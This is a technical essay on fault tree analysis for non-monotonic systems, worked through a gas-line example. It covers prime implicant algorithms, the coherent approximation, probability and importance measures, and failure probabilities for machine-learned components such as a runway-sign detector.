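In a monotonic tree, the analyst finds the minimal cut sets by listing the failed components on each path that ends in 1, ignoring the working ones, and deleting any set that contains another. Andrews and Tolo apply this method to (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C). The paths give {A, B}, {A, C} and {C}. Deleting {A, C}, which contains {C}, leaves {A, B} and {C} as the minimal cut sets.

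This shortcut fails for the gas line. Its paths to 1 are "A failed, B failed" and "A working, C failed", and neither corresponds to {B, C}. A path that takes the 0 branch at A records that A works, but not whether A has to work or its state makes no difference.

A different order of events does not help. With the order B, C, A, the diagram has five nodes and three paths to 1, which are {B, C}, {A, B, ¬C} and {¬A, ¬B, C}. The missing implicant now appears, but the other two include unnecessary conditions. No order can show all three prime implicants as paths, because every path fixes the state of the first event in the order, and each of A, B and C is absent from one of the prime implicants.

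### Splitting the list by one event

A theorem from circuit design solves this problem. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, attribute it to Coudert and Madre, who published it in 1992. It divides the prime implicants of φ into three groups according to the role of a chosen event, here A:

| Role of A | Prime implicants of φ | For the gas line |
|---|---|---|
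| Absent | The prime implicants of φ₁ ∧ φ₀ | {B, C} |
| Failed | A joined to each prime implicant of φ₁ that is not in the "absent" group | {A, B} |
| Working | ¬A joined to each prime implicant of φ₀ that is not in the "absent" group | {¬A, C} |

A product that does not mention A guarantees φ exactly when it guarantees both φ₁ and φ₀, which explains the first row. A product that includes A's failure needs to guarantee only φ₁. If it also guarantees φ₀, A is unnecessary, so the theorem excludes the product from the second row. The same reasoning explains the third row.

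The software applies the theorem to A, then to the next event within each smaller function, and so on down the diagram. Computing φ₁ ∧ φ₀ applies the consensus rule to everything below a node at once, instead of to one pair of products at a time, and is the step that takes the most computation. If A can do harm only by failing, φ₀ is never 1 when φ₁ is 0, so φ₁ ∧ φ₀ equals φ₀ and the software can skip the calculation.

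### Ways to store the answer

The main methods for non-monotonic trees all have to distinguish components that must work for the top event to occur from components whose state does not matter. They differ in how they store this distinction.

Coudert and Madre give each event two new variables. Presence, P, is 1 if the event belongs to the prime implicant. Sign, S, is 1 if the event must have failed and 0 if it must be working. For {¬A, C}, the diagram records P = 1 and S = 0 for A, P = 0 for B, and P = 1 and S = 1 for C. In *Exact and Truncated Computations of Prime Implicants of Coherent and Noncoherent Fault-Trees*, Dutuit and Rauzy (1997) brought this approach to fault trees with their program Aralia. The result is called a meta-products diagram. Each path to 1 is one prime implicant, so the diagram needs no further clean-up, but a path also passes through a node for each absent event.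 The gas line needs ten nodes, compared with three in the ordinary diagram.

Rauzy later used a more compact structure, Minato's zero-suppressed diagram. Its nodes stand for "A failed" or "A working" rather than for A itself, and the path for a prime implicant needs no node for an event absent from that implicant. The diagram for the gas line has five nodes: A, ¬A, C and two for B.

Beeson's consensus diagram, from a 2002 thesis at Loughborough University, keeps one node per event but adds a third branch to each node. Sharvia and Papadopoulos explain that the three branches stand for failed, working and irrelevant, and that the contents of the third are found by applying the consensus law.

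The ternary decision diagram of Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews also has three branches. The third leads to φ₁ ∧ φ₀, which the software calculates only for events that appear in the tree both with and without a negation. For other events, it leaves the branch empty. At the top of the gas line's diagram, the branches of A lead to B, C and B ∧ C, and following them gives the three prime implicants.

The finished ternary diagram may still contain redundant products. For A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), the three branches of A lead to 1, B and B, which gives the products {A}, {¬A, B} and {B}. A minimisation step then removes {¬A, B} because {B}, from the third branch, makes it redundant.

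Contini developed a labelled diagram at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which the software labels each node with the type of its event as it builds the diagram. The software uses these labels to calculate φ₁ ∧ φ₀ only for events that appear both as failures and as working states. This diagram also needs minimisation.

Sharvia and Papadopoulos wanted to keep the standard algorithm for monotonic trees, so their software treats "A failed" and "A working" as two unrelated events, each with its own node. If N stands for "A working", the gas line becomes (A ∧ B) ∨ (N ∧ C), which is monotonic in its four variables. The standard algorithm finds {A, B} and {N, C}. The software then restores the meaning of N, deletes any product that contains both A and N, and applies the consensus rule until it finds the hidden implicants, in this case {B, C}.

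This method needs little new code, and Sharvia and Papadopoulos built it into HiP-HOPS. But it leaves the hard part until the products are in an explicit list. A list of 41,388 products, the largest in the comparison below, has about 856 million pairs. Sharvia and Papadopoulos give no running times, so it is unclear how far the method scales.

### A comparison on thirteen industrial trees

Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews ran four of the methods on 13 medium-sized fault trees from industry. The trees had 19 to 41 gates, 42 to 88 basic events and 24 to 41,388 prime implicants. The node count for each method is the total number of nodes in two diagrams, the one the software builds first and the one that holds the final prime implicants. The time covers the whole process, from converting the fault tree to finishing the list of prime implicants.

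| Fault tree | Ternary | Zero-suppressed | Labelled | Meta-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,388 prime implicants | 784 nodes, 1.43 s | 580 nodes, 1.91 s | 2,942 nodes, 4.68 s | 2,207 nodes, 484 s |
| 7,433 prime implicants | 984 nodes, 0.20 s | 427 nodes, 0.24 s | 1,231 nodes, 34.9 s | 1,366 nodes, 10,531 s |
| 1,186 prime implicants | 1,276 nodes, 0.09 s | 869 nodes, 0.10 s | 2,991 nodes, 26.1 s | 3,356 nodes, 1,591 s |
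| 24 prime implicants | 412 nodes, 0.14 s | 283 nodes, 0.20 s | 685 nodes, 0.53 s | 613 nodes, 475 s |
| All 13 trees together | 7,474 nodes, 2.6 s | 5,631 nodes, 3.6 s | 17,877 nodes, 102 s | 19,938 nodes, 14,922 s |

The ternary and zero-suppressed diagrams clearly outperform the other methods, and the choice between them matters little at this scale. The ternary method was faster on every tree but one, where it took 0.07 seconds against 0.06, although Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews write that their method was faster on all of them. The zero-suppressed diagrams were smaller on eight of the 13 trees. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews have autonomous vehicles in mind, where engineers can build the diagram in advance and on-board storage matters more than conversion time. The node counts make the zero-suppressed diagram somewhat better for that use. The advantage of the ternary diagram is that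 engineers can use one structure to find both the prime implicants and the probability of the top event.

The result for meta-products is harder to interpret. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews attribute the method's slowness to the size of its diagrams, since every event needs two variables. But on the tree with 7,433 prime implicants, its final diagram had only about 40 per cent more nodes than the ternary method's, yet it took almost three hours instead of a fifth of a second. The final size cannot explain a factor of 50,000. Large intermediate results or a slow implementation might, but the published figures are not enough to tell which. Liem and Dubslaff still chose meta-products for their 2026 algorithm, so it would be premature to reject the method because of this test.

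A companion study by Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, on 16 trees that they simplified beforehand, produced the same ranking. Both studies are by the inventors of the ternary method. The 13-tree test used trees with at most 88 events, so it is weak evidence about the largest models in use.

### How many prime implicants can there be?

In a product, each event can be failed, working or absent, so n events allow 3ⁿ products. If only failures count, each event is either failed or absent, so there are 2ⁿ products. Rauzy gives these as the orders of magnitude for the number of prime implicants in the general and the monotonic case. For 20 events, the limits are about 3.5 billion and one million. The actual number is lower because no prime implicant may contain another, but it can still grow exponentially.

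For example, if an AND gate joins ten separate copies of the gas line function, the tree has 30 events. Each copy has three prime implicants, and combining one from each copy gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 prime implicants for the whole tree. If the analyst deletes the negations first, each copy has only the sets {A, B} and {C}, and the total falls to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The binary decision diagram needs only 30 nodes, three for each copy.

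A diagram can thus stay small while the list it represents becomes too long to read. But Rauzy warns that a binary decision diagram can also grow exponentially, and that its size depends heavily on the order of events. Event trees in the nuclear industry involve up to thousands of basic events, and building diagrams for them is still difficult. He adds that software can sometimes build the diagram for φ but not the one for its prime implicants, especially if the model is non-monotonic.

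Analysts of large models therefore apply cut-offs and keep only the causes that are probable enough or short enough. *Reduced ZBDD Construction Algorithms for Large Fault Trees Analysis* gives rules for building a zero-suppressed diagram that contains only these causes, including rules for non-monotonic trees. In such trees, it makes more sense for a limit on length to count only failures. Both prime implicants of the gas detection system have five members, two failures and three parts that nearly always work, so a limit of four members would discard every cause of the top event.

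Software can also find single prime implicants as they are needed. Liem and Dubslaff mention search methods that start from a known failure and use a logic solver to check, one condition at a time, whether the failure remains certain without it. Suppose A, B and C have all failed on the gas line. The search can drop A, because B and C together guarantee an explosion, but it must then keep both B and C. This gives the prime implicant {B, C} without building the whole list.

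### The coherent approximation

Many analysts avoid most of this work by accepting a monotonic tree in place of the exact one. To obtain the coherent approximation, they expand the tree into products, remove the impossible ones, delete every negated event from the rest, and strike out any set that contains another. For the gas line, {A, B} and {¬A, C} become {A, B} and {C}:

φ⁺ = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

The tree that Andrews and Tolo use as their monotonic example, (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C), is the same function as this approximation. It differs from φ in one of the eight states, where both the isolation valve and the relief valve have failed and there is no ignition source near the leak. The approximation counts that state as an explosion, but none occurs because the open isolation valve protects the upstream pipe.

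Deleting negations always errs in this direction, and it adds no more states than necessary. To prove this, write φ as P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₘ, where no product Pₖ requires the same event to be both failed and working. Let Fₖ be the set of events that must have failed in Pₖ, and Wₖ the set of those that must be working. Let φ⁺ be 1 when every event in at least one Fₖ has failed, and 0 otherwise.

1. φ⁺ is monotonic, because it contains only AND and OR gates over failures.
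2. φ⁺ is never below φ. If φ is 1 in some state, some Pₖ holds there, so all the members of Fₖ have failed and φ⁺ is 1 too.
3. No smaller monotonic function will do. Let h be any monotonic function that is never below φ, and take a state x in which φ⁺ is 1. All the members of some Fₖ have failed in x. Now let y be the state in which the members of Fₖ have failed and everything else works. Since Pₖ does not contradict itself, no member of Wₖ is also in Fₖ, so Pₖ holds in y. Then φ is 1 in y, and so is h. The state x is either y itself or y with additional failures, so h is 1 in x as well, because h is monotonic. Hence h is never below φ⁺.

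The coherent approximation φ⁺ is therefore the smallest monotonic function above φ. Since φ⁺ is 1 whenever φ is 1, it never understates the probability of the top event, even if components fail together for a common reason. This guarantee holds only for the complete function, so an analyst who uses a cut-off to discard some of its minimal cut sets could still underestimate the probability. How much φ⁺ overstates the probability depends on the failure probabilities of the components.

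The proof works for any expansion into products without contradictions, so every such expansion gives the same φ⁺. An analyst who wants only the approximation can skip the consensus rule, because a hidden implicant P ∧ Q always contains Q, which is already on the list once ¬X is removed from ¬X ∧ Q. The paths of the binary decision diagram also form such an expansion, so ignoring the working states on them, the shortcut that missed {B, C}, gives the coherent approximation exactly.

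Step 3 would fail if the list still contained contradictory products. Deleting ¬A from A ∧ ¬A ∧ B would leave {A, B}, which does not cause the top event. The result would still be monotonic and never below φ, but it would no longer be the smallest such function. The false cut sets of the gas detection system arose this way.

Rauzy (2001), in *Mathematical foundations of minimal cutsets*, distinguished minimal cut sets from prime implicants. His later survey defines the minimal cut sets of a non-monotonic tree as the prime implicants of its smallest monotonic approximation, and gives an algorithm that finds them without first finding the prime implicants of φ. For a chosen event A, the algorithm keeps the minimal cut sets of φ₀ and adds A to each minimal cut set of φ₁ that does not contain a minimal cut set of φ₀. For the gas line, this gives {C} and {A, B} without calculating φ₁ ∧ φ₀.

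Rauzy also allows a compromise, in which the analyst decides which working states are informative and the software deletes the other negations. For example, an analyst could keep "oil supply working" in the tree for the damaged pipe and let the software delete the thousands of entries for working relays and sensors.

### What the software does with a NOT gate

Fault tree tools use different methods, and users may not know which one their tool uses. According to Jahanian, Isograph's FaultTree+ simplifies trees with the basic rules of Boolean algebra, while ITEM Toolkit and Astra-3 use binary decision diagrams. He also says that some tools apply the coherent approximation automatically and others let the user switch it on or off, but he does not name them.

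Other programs do not accept negation. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, tested the open-source tool Storm-dft on a standard collection of fault trees but had to leave out three that contained NOT gates, because the tool's algorithm for minimal cut sets relies on monotonicity. The FaultTree package for the statistics language R offers a method named "prime-implicants" alongside MOCUS, but R Documentation's *Fault Tree Minimal Cut Set Determination* presents both as ways to find minimal cut sets, so the method may not find hidden implicants, despite its name.

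Two small trees are enough to find out how a tool treats negation:

| Treatment of NOT gates | Result for (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) | Result for (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A |
|---|---|---|
| All prime implicants | {A, B}, {¬A, C}, {B, C} | {¬A, B} |
| Expansion without the consensus rule | {A, B}, {¬A, C} | {¬A, B} |
| Coherent approximation after expansion | {A, B}, {C} | {B} |
| Output of every NOT gate set to 1 before expansion | {A, B}, {C} | {A}, {B} |

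The last treatment, an approximation that Jahanian describes as treating the outputs of NOT gates as certain, needs the most care. If a program applies it before expanding the tree, it reports {A} as a cause of an event that A makes impossible.

Recent research on fault trees still often starts from the monotonic case. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), for instance, defines standard fault trees as having no negations, which makes them coherent. New algorithms for prime implicants come largely from general work on Boolean functions. Liem and Dubslaff, for example, consider cases where some combinations of inputs are impossible or of no interest. Existing programs list all the prime implicants and then check each one, so they can handle only small problems. Liem and Dubslaff instead remove the unwanted implicants inside the meta-products diagram. One of their filters keeps a prime implicant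 only if it is compatible with at least one permitted state.

Liem and Dubslaff do not apply the method to fault trees, but it would work for one with a valve that can't be stuck open and stuck shut at once. An analyst could state this restriction separately, and the filter would delete every prime implicant that requires both faults. It would not shorten the others. For example, if a prime implicant contains "stuck open" and "not stuck shut", the filter would keep both conditions, even though the second follows from the first.

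## How are probability and importance calculated once failures can help?

After finding the causes of the top event, an engineer wants to know how probable it is and which part to improve. Both calculations change when the tree contains a biform event. The gas line example is small enough to calculate by hand.

### The probability of an explosion

Jahanian uses a version of the gas line in which the leak is an event of its own. Let L be the leak, V the failure of the isolation valve to close, I the presence of an ignition source near the leak, and R the failure of the relief valve to open. An explosion then has the structure function

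φ = L ∧ ((V ∧ I) ∨ (¬V ∧ R))

All four events are independent and have a probability of 0.05. The isolation valve can't fail and work at once, so the probabilities of the two halves simply add up:

Q = q_L (q_V q_I + (1 − q_V) q_R) = 0.05 × (0.0025 + 0.0475) = 0.0025

Software can do the same on a binary decision diagram. At the node for an event x, it calculates q_x Q₁ + (1 − q_x) Q₀, where Q₁ and Q₀ are the probabilities already found for the two branches. In *ASTRA 3.x*, the manual for the program that uses Contini's labelled diagrams, Contini and Matuzas (2011) apply this rule to every node, whether or not its event is biform. The result is exact, and the software does not need to find the prime implicants.

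The older method is inclusion–exclusion, which adds the probabilities of all the causes, subtracts those of pairs, adds those of triples, and so on. When every event is a rare failure, the terms shrink quickly and the software can stop early. Jahanian points out that working states have probabilities close to 1, so in a non-monotonic tree the terms may shrink slowly and the calculation can take a very long time.

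The coherent approximation replaces φ with L ∧ ((V ∧ I) ∨ R), which has a probability of 0.00261875. This is 4.75 per cent too high.

### An upper bound below the true value

For monotonic trees, the product bound 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₘ) is never below Q. Some programs use a sharper version, which first takes out the events that all the causes share. Here that is L, so the software applies the product formula to the rest and multiplies the result by 0.05. Jahanian compares the formulas on three lists of causes:

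| List of causes | Exact | Product bound, L taken out | Plain product bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {L, V, I}, {L, ¬V, R} | 0.002500 | 0.002494 | 0.0024997 | 0.002500 |
| The same with {L, R, I} | 0.002500 | 0.002613 | 0.002624 | 0.002625 |
| Coherent approximation: {L, V, I}, {L, R} | 0.002619 | 0.002619 | 0.002625 | 0.002625 |

In the first row, both product bounds are below the exact value. The formula with L factored out subtracts 0.0025 × 0.0475 inside the brackets for the chance that the two causes occur together. They cannot occur together, because they need the isolation valve in opposite states, so the result is about a quarter of one per cent too low.

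That error is trivial, but a safety case that relies on an upper bound needs a true one. Adding the third prime implicant raises the bound above the exact value for the gas line, but this does not work for every tree. An exclusive-or gate has only two prime implicants, {A, ¬B} and {¬A, B}. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the product bound is 0.4375, which is below the exact value of 0.5.

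Both lists that describe φ correctly give 0.0025 in the exact column, and they differ only when the analyst puts them into an approximate formula. The exact values therefore do not support the broader conclusion Jahanian draws from such figures, that two logically equivalent lists can give different results and so the analyst has to choose between them by engineering judgement.

### When a better valve raises the risk

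To see what a more reliable isolation valve would achieve, differentiate Q with respect to q_V:

∂Q/∂q_V = q_L (q_I − q_R)

With all the probabilities at 0.05, this is zero. A valve that always closes and a valve that never closes both give an explosion probability of 0.0025. Yet the valve often decides the outcome. If there is a leak and exactly one of I and R has occurred, there is an explosion with the valve in one position and none with it in the other. The probability of such a situation is

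0.05 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.00475

In half of these cases closing the valve prevents the explosion, and in the other half it causes one. The two effects cancel.

If the site removes most of the ignition sources near the pipe and q_I falls to 0.01, the derivative becomes 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.05) = −0.002, so a more reliable isolation valve makes an explosion more probable. With the current valve, the probability is 0.0024. A perfect valve would raise it to 0.0025, and a valve that never closed would lower it to 0.0005.

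The coherent approximation gives about 0.00252 in this case, which is only 5 per cent too high. But its derivative with respect to q_V is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 = +0.000475, so an engineer who relied on it would buy a better isolation valve and increase the risk. This is a more serious fault than the 5 per cent overestimate, and it shows that a conservative estimate of risk can still change in the wrong direction.

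These results don't justify removing the isolation valve, because the top event covers only explosions. An open valve lets gas escape, a hazard with its own fault tree. The relief valve is the better one to improve. The derivative with respect to q_R is q_L (1 − q_V) = 0.0475, and once q_R is below q_I, improving the isolation valve reduces the risk again.

The sign can also change with time. A relief valve's failure goes unnoticed until the next test, and Contini and Matuzas give the probability that such a part has failed t hours after a successful test as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. If λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour and q_I is constant at 0.05, q_R exceeds q_I after about 5,130 hours, or seven months. If the site tests the relief valve once a year, a working isolation valve lowers the probability of an explosion for the first seven months and raises it for the other five. Testing every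 six months would avoid the reversal.

*Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) describes a general test called time consistency. A system is time consistent for a component if, at every moment, knowing that the component has failed does not lower the probability of system failure. If a system is not time consistent for a component, there are times after which it is better to leave that component unrepaired. The gas line with yearly tests is not time consistent for the isolation valve.

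### Failure criticality and repair criticality

Many of the importance measures that engineers use to rank components build on one that Birnbaum published in 1969. The Birnbaum importance of a component is the probability that the system is in a critical state for it, in which the top event occurs if the component fails but not if it works. In a monotonic tree, this probability equals the derivative ∂Q/∂qᵢ. The two differ for the isolation valve, which has a derivative of 0 but a 0.00475 probability of deciding the outcome.

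Jackson proposed an extension to non-monotonic systems in 1983. According to Contini and Matuzas (2010), in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, he took the absolute value of the derivative so that he could still rank the components. This removes the minus sign and the information it carried, and the isolation valve in Jahanian's example would still have an importance of zero.

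Andrews and Beeson checked Jackson's measure against his own example, which has three components. For each component they listed the four joint states of the other two, marked those in which the component decides the outcome, and added up their probabilities. Jackson's figures were wrong, and so was his ranking. Andrews and Beeson replaced his measure with two separate probabilities:

- Failure criticality, Gᶠᵢ, is the probability that φ(1ᵢ, x) = 1 and φ(0ᵢ, x) = 0, so that a failure of component i brings on the top event.
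- Repair criticality, Gʳᵢ, is the probability that φ(1ᵢ, x) = 0 and φ(0ᵢ, x) = 1, so that a repair brings it on.

Their sum is the probability that the component decides the outcome, and their difference is the derivative. For the isolation valve:

| | q_I = 0.05 | q_I = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure criticality, q_L q_I (1 − q_R) | 0.002375 | 0.000475 |
| Repair criticality, q_L (1 − q_I) q_R | 0.002375 | 0.002475 |
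| Sum | 0.00475 | 0.00295 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.002 |

The coherent approximation keeps the first row and omits the second, which is why its derivative had the wrong sign. The split predates 2003. Contini and Matuzas find equivalent pairs of measures in papers by Zhang and Mei (1985) and Becker and Camarinopoulos (1993).

To calculate the two criticalities, Andrews and Beeson write Q with the failure probability q and the working probability p as separate variables and differentiate with respect to each. The method needs the consensus term. With φ₁ and φ₀ for what remains of φ when the valve has failed or works, Contini and Matuzas write

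Q = q_V · P(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₀) + p_V · P(¬φ₁ ∧ φ₀) + P(φ₁ ∧ φ₀)

The derivative with respect to q_V is then the failure criticality, 0.002375. The shorter expression q_V · P(φ₁) + p_V · P(φ₀) gives the same Q but a derivative of P(φ₁) = 0.0025, which is too high because it includes the cases where the explosion happens whatever the valve does. These cases are the prime implicant {L, R, I}, so leaving it out gives the wrong importance.

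### Adding or subtracting the two parts

Later papers differ on how to combine the two criticalities. Andrews and Beeson add them, and Borgonovo's slides contrast this sum with a difference credited to Vaurio. In *Importances of components and events in non-coherent systems and risk models* (2016), Vaurio in fact suggests several versions, each with its own interpretation and uses, and writes them as Boolean functions so that ordinary fault tree software can evaluate them for large systems.

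*On the Boolean Extension of the Birnbaum Importance to Non-Coherent Systems* (Aliee, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2017) defines criticality as a Boolean expression and importance as the probability that the expression is true. The analyst can then treat "component i is critical" as the top event of another fault tree. One such expression is the exclusive-or of φ(1ᵢ, x) and φ(0ᵢ, x), which equals 1 whenever component i decides the outcome. The probability that it equals 1 is the sum of the two criticalities.

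An engineer considering buying a more reliable part needs the difference, because it gives the effect on Q. The sum is more useful to an operator deciding which parts to monitor during an emergency, because a high sum means that the part's state matters. Since either number alone can mislead, an analyst should report the two criticalities separately. With all probabilities at 0.05, for example, the isolation valve looks irrelevant by the difference but looks like a good candidate for improvement by the sum.

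If a component has a high repair criticality, Andrews and Beeson advise reducing the probability of the conditions that make its repair dangerous, rather than making the component less reliable. For the isolation valve, this again means improving the relief valve.

*Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis* (Beeson and Andrews, 2003) also extends other measures in the same way. One of them, the criticality measure, multiplies the failure criticality by q and the repair criticality by p, then divides both by Q. This gives the share of explosions in which the component's state was decisive. In Jahanian's example, the isolation valve's failure is decisive in 4.75 per cent of explosions and its correct closing in 90.25 per cent. Its state makes no difference in the remaining 5 per cent. Because the valve works correctly in more than nine explosions out of ten, an investigator who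 looked only for broken parts would usually find nothing wrong with it.

Beeson and Andrews apply their measures to a fuller version of the gas line. The leak can be in the pipe or at a flange, and the isolation unit consists of a valve and a controller that both have to work. The tree has eight prime implicants. The Fussell–Vesely measure of an event is the probability that some cause containing the event is present, divided by Q. The failure of the relief valve ranks first on this measure, followed by the working states of the isolation valve and its controller. Beeson and Andrews conclude that the relief valve should be improved first, which fits the ranking. They also recommend that any work on the isolation unit concentrate on the controller, the unit's less reliable part. That advice is sound only if an ignition source near the leak is more probable than a failed relief valve, and the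 Fussell–Vesely measure does not show whether it is.

### How often the top event begins

Q is the probability that the system is in the failed state at a given moment. For an event such as an explosion, engineers usually want to know how often the system enters that state. Let wᵢ(t) be the rate at which component i fails at time t, averaged over all the states it could be in, and let vᵢ(t) be the corresponding rate of repairs. If the component has a constant failure rate λ and repair rate μ, then w = λ(1 − q), because only a working component can fail, and v = μq, because only a failed one can be repaired.

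Because a repair can also start the top event in a non-monotonic system, Andrews and Beeson add a second term to the usual formula for the expected number of system failures between times 0 and T:

W(0, T) = ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ [Gᶠᵢ(t) wᵢ(t) + Gʳᵢ(t) vᵢ(t)] dt

Each product is the rate at which component i changes state multiplied by the probability that the change matters. On Jackson's example, Andrews and Beeson got the same result from the formula as from Inagaki and Henley's longer 1980 method, which works directly from the prime implicants.

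The formula must be adjusted for some parts. Beeson and Andrews distinguish initiating events, which set off the accident, from enabling events, which must already be in place when it starts. A leak or an ignition source can be either. The isolation and relief valves are idle safety equipment, so Beeson and Andrews treat them only as enabling. Contini and Matuzas therefore set the failure and repair rates of enabling events to zero in the frequency calculation and use only their probabilities.

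For the isolation valve, this assumes that nobody frees it during a leak. If gas is escaping, the relief valve is broken and there is no ignition source nearby, a technician who gets the stuck valve to close bursts the pipe upstream. The repair is then an initiating event, so its rate belongs in the formula. Vaurio warns more generally of possible design problems when a component that can start an accident is also part of a safety function meant to prevent one.

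### How large is the error of the coherent approximation?

The simplest non-monotonic function, ¬A ∧ B, shows how far off the approximation can be. If A and B are independent, the exact probability is (1 − q_A) q_B. The coherent approximation drops the requirement that A works and gives q_B, which is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − q_A):

| Probability that A has failed | Factor by which the approximation is too high |
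|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Contini and Matuzas call the results of the approximation accurate and conservative in safety applications because working states have a probability very close to 1. The results are always conservative for the probability of the failed state, since φ⁺ is provably never below φ. Their accuracy depends on the failure probability in the first column of the table. They are reasonably accurate for a relay but inaccurate for a part that fails once in every two demands.

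Several moderately unreliable parts can together cause a large error too. If a cause requires 20 independent parts to work and each has a 5 per cent chance of having failed, the approximation is too high by a factor of 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8. In other trees the error is limited because the working state appears in only some of the causes. For the gas line with q_I = q_R, the relative error is q_V (1 − q_I), so even an isolation valve that fails half the time makes the result only 47.5 per cent too high.

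The guarantee does not extend to frequency, which the coherent approximation can underestimate. Suppose that B has failed permanently, while A runs for 900 hours on average before failing and takes 100 hours to repair. The top event ¬A ∧ B is present whenever A works, which is 90 per cent of the time. It begins again after every repair of A, which happens once per 1,000 hours, or about 8.8 times a year. The coherent approximation is B alone. It gives a probability of 1, which is above the true value of 0.9, but a frequency of zero, because B never changes state.

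B does not have to be permanently broken for this to happen. Suppose that both parts fail and are repaired at constant rates and have settled into a steady state. The top event begins when B fails while A works, or when A is repaired while B is down:

exact frequency = (1 − q_A) w_B + q_B v_A

The approximation gives w_B. In a steady state each part is repaired as often as it fails, so w_B equals μ_B q_B, and v_A is μ_A q_A. Substituting these gives

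exact frequency − approximate frequency = q_A q_B (μ_A − μ_B)

The approximation therefore understates the frequency whenever repairs to A are faster than repairs to B, and the error can be large even if A rarely fails. If A is down 1 per cent of the time and takes 10 hours to repair, and B takes 1,000 hours, then A fails and comes back about once on average while B is down. Each return starts the top event again, so the top event begins about twice as often as the approximation indicates, although the error in its probability is only 1 per cent.

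ASTRA avoids this error for the top event because it calculates the frequency on the full diagram before removing any negated events. It then removes them to list the minimal cut sets, so the frequencies it reports for individual cut sets can still be too low.

How much the error matters depends on whether the top event can happen more than once. If a single occurrence destroys the plant, the analyst needs the probability of at least one occurrence. The approximation does not underestimate this probability, because φ⁺ is 1 whenever φ is 1. The expected number of times φ⁺ becomes 1 is also a safe bound if the analyst adds the probability that φ⁺ is already 1 at the start. In the example with B permanently failed, that probability is 1, and leaving it out would give a bound of zero for an accident that is certain to happen. If the top event can recur and does harm each time, such as a toxic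 release that starts whenever a pump comes back into service, the analyst needs the exact formula with its repair term.

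## What counts as a failure of a learned component?

The formulas for probability and frequency need a failure probability for every component. An engineer can estimate one for a relay by running many relays until they break. When a relay sticks because its contacts have worn, this is called a random hardware failure, since nobody can predict which operation will be its last.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers neural networks that have stopped learning before they enter service. Such a network is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output. If it misses a sign in one image, it will miss the sign whenever it receives exactly that image again, and so will a new copy of the network on new hardware. Engineers call this a systematic failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf,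 2023) cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, the documentation or a similar factor can remove the cause.

This difference affects the fault tree. If two independent relays each fail with probability 0.01, an AND gate gives 0.0001 for the failure of both. Two copies of one network with the same failure probability always fail together when they read the same image, so they form a single basic event and the probability that both fail is still 0.01. A learned component can also recover without repair. A detector that misses signs against a low sun fails when the aircraft turns towards the sun and works again when it turns away.

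### Probability from the inputs

Since the network is fixed, the element of chance comes from its inputs. Pai defines the failure probability of a network f as

P(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. P(x) is the probability that x is the next input in use, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The failure probability is the share of inputs that the network answers wrongly, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same definition for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. It treats this measure as an extension of the probability of failure on demand, the usual measure for safety equipment that acts only when called on.

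The weights matter as much as the network. Take an invented detector that looks for a sign in images from two airports:

| Condition | Signs missed, per image | Share of images, airport 1 | Share of images, airport 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| Low sun | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| **Failure probability** | | **2.3%** | **7.7%** |

The network's failure probability more than triples between the airports, although the network itself is unchanged. A relay's failure probability also depends on its surroundings, such as heat and damp, but these act by damaging the relay.

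A test can give a third figure: the detector misses about 20 per cent of the signs if the test set contains equal numbers of clear, rainy and sunny images. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls the share of wrong answers in a test the measured failure rate and points out that it is calculated as if all inputs were equally probable. It is only a proxy for the failure rate in use, so testers should choose inputs that reflect the expected operating conditions.

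A miss and a false alarm usually need separate basic events, because they lead to different accidents. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives each its own probability and defines both over all classifications, including those where there is nothing to detect. An analyst has to check whether a fault tree needs this kind of probability or one that applies only when there is something to detect. If one image in a hundred contains a sign and the detector misses a tenth of the signs, the probability of a miss is 0.1 per image with a sign but 0.001 per image overall. If the tree already has the event "sign ahead", the correct figure is 0.1, because using 0.001 would count the rarity of signs twice and make the result a hundred times too low.

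Any such figure is also valid only for a limited time. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods without a significant software update or a change in the operating environment. An aircraft manufacturer can freeze a network that it owns, but many newer applications depend on a large model that another company maintains. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that the supplier may update such a model outside the system owner's control. After an update, the failure probability from earlier tests applies only to the previous version.

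### A fault tree for a missed runway sign

In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, Pai works through the whole calculation for such a system, adapting and correcting a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead during taxiing, and a neural network examines each image for "No Entry" signs, which mark restricted areas of the airport. Further software uses several images to determine whether there really is a sign and signals the braking controller, which alerts the crew through the flight warning system. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

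The failure probability in the fault tree should be the probability that the whole learned component fails to confirm a sign at all, not the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image.

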